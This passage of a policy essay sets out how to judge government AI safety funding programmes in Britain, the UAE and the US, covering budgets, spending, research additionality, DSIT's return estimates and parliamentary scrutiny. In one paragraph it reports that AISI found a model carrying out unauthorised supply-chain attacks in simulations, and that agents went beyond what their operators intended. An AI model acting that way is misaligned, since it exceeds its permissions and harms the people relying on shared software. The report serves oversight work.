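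AI Now's essay describes the country's AI industrial policy as a security regime. If that is right, the state will pay first for tools that protect its own systems and infrastructure, and its work so far fits that pattern. The policies on AI set security requirements, the laboratory certifies products against known attacks, and the partnership between TII and MBZUAI is about cybersecurity. Many countries start with security because ministers understand the threat. But Emirati companies and agencies would probably buy most of this work anyway, while alignment and interpretability research depend much more on someone choosing to fund them.

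MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power* is more favourable, presenting the UAE's approach as an alternative to secrecy, built on standards, monitoring and shared responsibility. Standards help, and a certification mark could push companies to fix obvious weaknesses. But standards work best when people already know what makes a system safe, which is still a research question for the most capable models.

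A shortage of senior researchers would limit even a sincere programme. Few senior safety researchers live in the UAE, so a new institute would mostly hire them away from laboratories in California and London. That would move research to Abu Dhabi without adding much to the total. Training students at MBZUAI would add more, but slowly.

Grants abroad would avoid most of these problems. Abu Dhabi could pay for research at foreign universities, let independent reviewers choose the projects and allow the researchers to publish whatever they found. Canada's CIFAR already funds projects assessed by the reviewers of Britain's Alignment Project, and the UAE could ask to join the next similar scheme. Without first hiring any researchers, Abu Dhabi could contribute $24 million, which would pay for 40 projects, two-thirds as many as the Alignment Project funded in its first round.

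## Judging whether a programme delivers

The programmes described so far range from grants for mathematicians to a laboratory that certifies AI products, but governments announce them all in similar language. Six questions help to tell them apart. Readers should be able to answer most of them from public documents, and it is useful to know which ones they can't.

### Is the money new?

Comparing an announcement with the same body's previous budget can show whether the money is new. British departments publish spending plans by year, and documents such as DSIT's Supplementary Estimates memorandum explain mid-year changes.

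The usual mistake is to count the same money more than once. AISI's £240 million appeared in the Spending Review of June 2025, in DSIT's research plans that October, and in the annual report that DSIT (2026) published the following July. It is also part of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget, which is part of the government's £86 billion. The annual report accurately calls the £240 million "continued investment", though AISI's annual funding fell slightly.

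### Has the government spent it?

A department's accounts show what it actually spent, which British officials call the outturn, rather than what it budgeted. Dated grant lists show who received the money. In its research plans, DSIT warns that the figures "will not necessarily reconcile to outturn data". The research agency ARIA was due to receive £184 million in 2025–26, but the annual report gives its spending as £152 million, 17% less, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same things. The report's chart of spending has no separate entry for AISI, so it does not show whether the institute used its £66 million.

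Spending less than planned is sometimes sensible. DSIT's plans allow it to take money away from grant calls that attract few applicants, which is better than funding weak proposals. But an institute that underspends because it can't hire anyone has a more serious problem.

The National Audit Office, which audits British government departments, gave DSIT a clean audit opinion for 2024–25. This means the accounts give a true and fair view of the department's finances. A department could spend its money badly and still get a clean opinion, provided it followed the rules and recorded the spending correctly.

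### What does the money pay for?

Grant lists, tender documents and a body's formal remit show whether the money pays for research, testing, certification or infrastructure. Any sum that the government has not divided among these uses should stay in its own category.

Headlines are an unreliable guide to how much public money goes to AI safety research. On 3 April 2026 one website published two articles about the same American budget. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, credited US CAISI with all $55 million that Congress had set aside for AI work at NIST. Almeida (2026), in *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research*, gave the centre $10 million and other AI research $45 million. Almeida's version is much closer to what Congress wrote, although Congress set the $10 million as a maximum. Not all of that money is for research, because the centre's tasks,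 according to NIST, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is trade diplomacy.

Testing and certification are also easy to confuse. The AI Security Institute says that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a model, whereas the UAE's laboratory awards a certificate. Both testing and certification can make AI safer by exposing faults, but neither necessarily produces a new method for preventing them.

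### Can the researchers publish bad news?

Grant contracts and access agreements determine who may edit or delay a finding. Many are confidential, so a body's publications are often the best available evidence of how independent it is. Counting publications is misleading, because a hundred papers might include none that a minister or a company disliked. A single finding that embarrassed somebody with power over the researchers is more useful evidence.

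In September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks through software that other people rely on. OpenAI had given £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project only months before. AISI has also disclosed a problem of its own. Narayan's statement to Parliament that month, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), listed AISI among the organisations that had reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended.

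There is less evidence that AISI could publish a finding that embarrassed the government. It withholds some results because they contain sensitive material, but outsiders can't check whether that is always the reason.

US CAISI's record is weaker. The assessments NIST lists include two of Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and reporting faults in those models does not embarrass the US government. The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing its safety reports.

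The source of a researcher's money also affects publication. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, describes a study of 22 American universities. When federal funding fell, researchers published less, especially basic research, and became twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent. This was partly because they shifted to private funders, which more often kept the results for commercial use. The study is some of the best evidence that private money cannot fully replace public money.

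### Would the work have happened anyway?

Economists call research additional if it would not have happened without public money. A list of grant holders' publications cannot show this, because good researchers publish with or without a particular grant. Applicants' own assurances aren't much more reliable. Better evidence comes from evaluations that follow rejected applicants as well as successful ones.

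Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, did something similar for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Funders favour promising fields, and promising fields produce more inventions anyway, so a simple comparison would give the grants too much credit. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this by using an accident of the NIH's rules:

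1. Committees score the applications, and each NIH institute funds the best ones in order until its budget runs out.
2. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are of about the same quality, so which of them win is close to chance.
3. A research area should therefore win about half of its applications near the cutoff. If it has ten and wins seven, it has received a windfall of two grants.
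4. Areas with larger windfalls can then be compared with the rest, to see whether companies later took out more patents in them.

An extra $10 million of NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 additional private patents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 5.3. A different method, which followed areas over time without using the windfalls, gave 3.2 with a much smaller margin of error. Both figures count all private patents in related areas, including those that never cite NIH research. If the grants had merely replaced research that companies would have paid for, the total would not have risen. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

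Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019) used a similar cutoff to study awards to small companies. More than 4,500 companies applied to two offices of the Energy Department between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and Howell compared those just above the cutoff with those just below it.

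A first award of up to $150,000 increased a company's later patents, weighted by citations from other patents, by about 250%. It also raised employment by 19% and revenue by 15%. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the research, found that the award raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

Second awards of up to $1 million achieved much less per dollar. They doubled weighted patents but had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. The evidence on them is also weaker, because each competition had too few applicants for Howell to use the rankings. Among first awards, the effect on patents shrank by 20% for every award a company had already won. Howell concludes in the NBER article that companies with many awards seem to use public money in place of private money.

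Wallsten (2000), cited in Howell's slides for the National Academies, compared 367 companies that won these awards with 90 that were rejected. The study found that the awards had no measurable effect on employment and displaced private research. Its sample was about a tenth the size of Howell's, which is a reason to give it less weight. Neither approach captures all the benefits to other companies. According to *Nurturing America's Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, each patent from an Energy Department award holder leads to three more from other companies and inventors.

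### How far this applies to AI safety

Based on these studies, grants for AI safety probably produce some research that would not otherwise exist, but the studies' estimates of the size of the effect can't be applied to AI safety. Patents are a poor measure of safety research because it does most good when anyone can copy it. A better measure would be how many other laboratories use a method.

Rejected applicants also have different alternatives. Philanthropists already give far more to AI safety than AISI does, so an alignment researcher AISI rejects may well find funding elsewhere. A public grant might then merely free a foundation to fund its next choice, which is useful only if that choice is good. Public money is more likely to add to the total amount of safety research when it brings in people from outside the field, such as the economists in the Alignment Project, who would probably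 have studied something else.

Howell's results suggest starting with small awards to newcomers and offer some support for broad calls for proposals. In US Air Force competitions, companies that could propose anything they thought useful produced more patents and more technology that the military adopted. Winning a competition on a tightly specified topic had no measurable effect. Energy companies and military suppliers are very different from alignment theorists, so a funder should treat this evidence as a reason to try both kinds of call and compare them.

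AISI could cheaply test whether its grants fund research that would not have happened otherwise. It shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, so in two years it could ask the other 41 applicants what they did instead. If most of them had done the same research with other money, the grants added little. Comparing only the ten proposals on either side of the funding cutoff would be fairer but would detect only a very large effect, so AISI would need to combine several rounds or work with other funders.

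The value of a public institute's testing depends on what other testers already do. METR already examines Anthropic's models without charging, so a second team running the same tests would add only a check on METR's results. AISI adds more when it uses classified intelligence, which METR cannot normally see.

### The claim that £1 yields £8

DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money draws in £2 of private research money and yields £8 of net benefit in the long run. The estimate appears in the department's research plans, on the same page as AISI's budget.

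DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) explains both numbers. The £2 comes from a 2020 study by the consultancy Oxford Economics. It is an average for all British public research, and the private money arrives over 15 years. Other estimates vary widely, and nobody knows the precise figure. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *BIS may be understating the returns on investing in R&D* (2015) reported that the government was then using 85p, while a new analysis suggested £1.36. A 2024 study put it at £3 to £4, which makes DSIT's choice cautious by comparison.

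The £8 figure is the sum of two kinds of benefit over 60 years. The direct benefit is that each pound of public research raises private-sector productivity by 40p a year, starting after six years, and DSIT assumes that this gain fades by 5% a year. At the Treasury's usual discount rate of 3.5%, that is worth about £3.90 today, or £2.90 after subtracting the original pound. The remaining £5 or so must come from the private research that public money attracts, so the £8 figure depends heavily on the £2 figure. The direct benefit is also slow to arrive, with only about £1.40 of it coming in the first ten years.

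As an average for all of Britain's public research, £8 of benefits per £1 is a defensible estimate with a wide margin of error. It should not be used to value AISI, for example by multiplying the institute's £240 million by eight to get £1.9 billion of benefits. DSIT says the figure "is not applied to individual programmes or specific portfolios". AISI accounts for about 0.4% of the department's research budget and is far from a representative sample of it.

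The estimate also counts private-sector productivity, although safety research is mainly meant to prevent harm. DSIT cites AISI's work on safeguards as an example of a benefit it can't yet include. The true return could be far above £8 if the institute helped to prevent a catastrophe, or below zero if its work changed nothing.

Attracting private money is a doubtful aim for safety research. Suppose a publicly funded method for controlling AI agents persuades companies to invest more in building powerful ones. Under DSIT's approach, the extra investment would count as a success, even though anyone worried that safety research speeds up AI development would see at least some of it as harmful.

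### Has it changed how models are built or released?

Developers' safety reports sometimes describe the faults outsiders found and what the company did about them. The best evidence that a programme delivers would be a fault reported by a public body, a change made by the developer, and a second test showing that the change worked. Lists of activities are weaker evidence. For example, DSIT's annual report mentions that AISI has tested more than 30 models, but that count does not show whether the tests led to any fixes.

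There is some evidence that the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has led to changes in models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work with Anthropic and OpenAI to strengthen their safeguards, and both companies have published their own accounts. All three organisations benefit from reporting successful cooperation. Still, companies don't readily admit that outsiders found vulnerabilities in their products, so the accounts are probably right that some safeguards improved. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because a model with better safeguards may have the same aims as before.

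Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that US CAISI was only peripherally involved when the American government held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and that the centre lacks money, authority and influence. Those decisions are therefore weak evidence of the centre's success.

DSIT places AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator of success is the percentage of adults who recently saw potentially harmful content online. That percentage doesn't measure changes in AI models or how well AISI finds dangerous abilities in them.

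### What inquiries and auditors have found

The most thorough public examination so far is *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It calls AISI's work "invaluable" and the institute an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But it points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

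The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They include the lack of:

- legal powers to demand access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- powers to restrict or stop a release
- adequate protection for whistleblowers.

A bigger research budget would fill few of these gaps, since most of them require legislation.

In its report, the committee judges policy more than it evaluates what AISI achieved with its money. The inquiry opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four AI companies, and then from AISI and government officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). The committee ordered its report to be printed four weeks later, which left little time to examine individual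 grants or tests.

Another committee has questioned the independence of ARIA, which runs the Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to remain at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked how the government had assessed it and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Her concern about who oversees the money is legitimate, but the letter contains no evidence that ARIA favoured the company.

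Auditors seem to have paid less attention to safety institutes. Recent reports in the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* list include value-for-money reports on research infrastructure and on grants from UKRI, Britain's main research funder, but none on AISI. Recent audits by the inspector general of the US Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, include one on NIST's subsidies for chipmakers but none on CAISI. Both auditors may have concentrated on larger sums, since AISI receives less than 0.5% of what DSIT's departmental group spends each year.

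Reviewers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, recognised its scientific excellence but wanted a clearer purpose and stronger delivery, according to Digital Watch's *UK Research and Innovation review calls for reform at The Alan Turing*. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* says significant change is needed. UKRI asked for a plan and critical success factors by September 2026, followed by an independent assessment of both. A similar review of AISI would be worth having before ministers decide how to spend its extra £120 million.

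### Three programmes compared

| Question | AISI (United Kingdom) | National AI Test and Validation Lab (UAE) | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the money new? | The £240 million continued existing funding at a slightly lower level. The £120 million is additional, but its period is unknown. | Unknown | Unknown; Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2026 |
| Has the government spent it? | Unknown; no separate entry in DSIT's spending chart | Unknown | Unknown |
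| What does it pay for? | Testing, its own research, and grants | Testing and certification | Testing, standards, and promotion of American AI |
| Can researchers publish bad news? | Yes about developers, with some results withheld; unknown about the state | Unknown | Doubtful; it has published on Chinese models but reportedly stopped its safety reports |
| Would the work have happened anyway? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
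| Has it changed models or releases? | Probably some safeguards; no clear evidence on alignment | Unknown | Little evidence; it was peripheral to the main release decisions of 2026 |

Missing information should not count against a programme, particularly one as new as the Emirati laboratory. Its owners could fill several of the gaps by publishing its annual cost and how many systems fail. Buyers learn little from the certificate if nearly every product passes at the first attempt. But if many fail and their developers fix the faults and try again, the laboratory is making products safer, even without doing any research.
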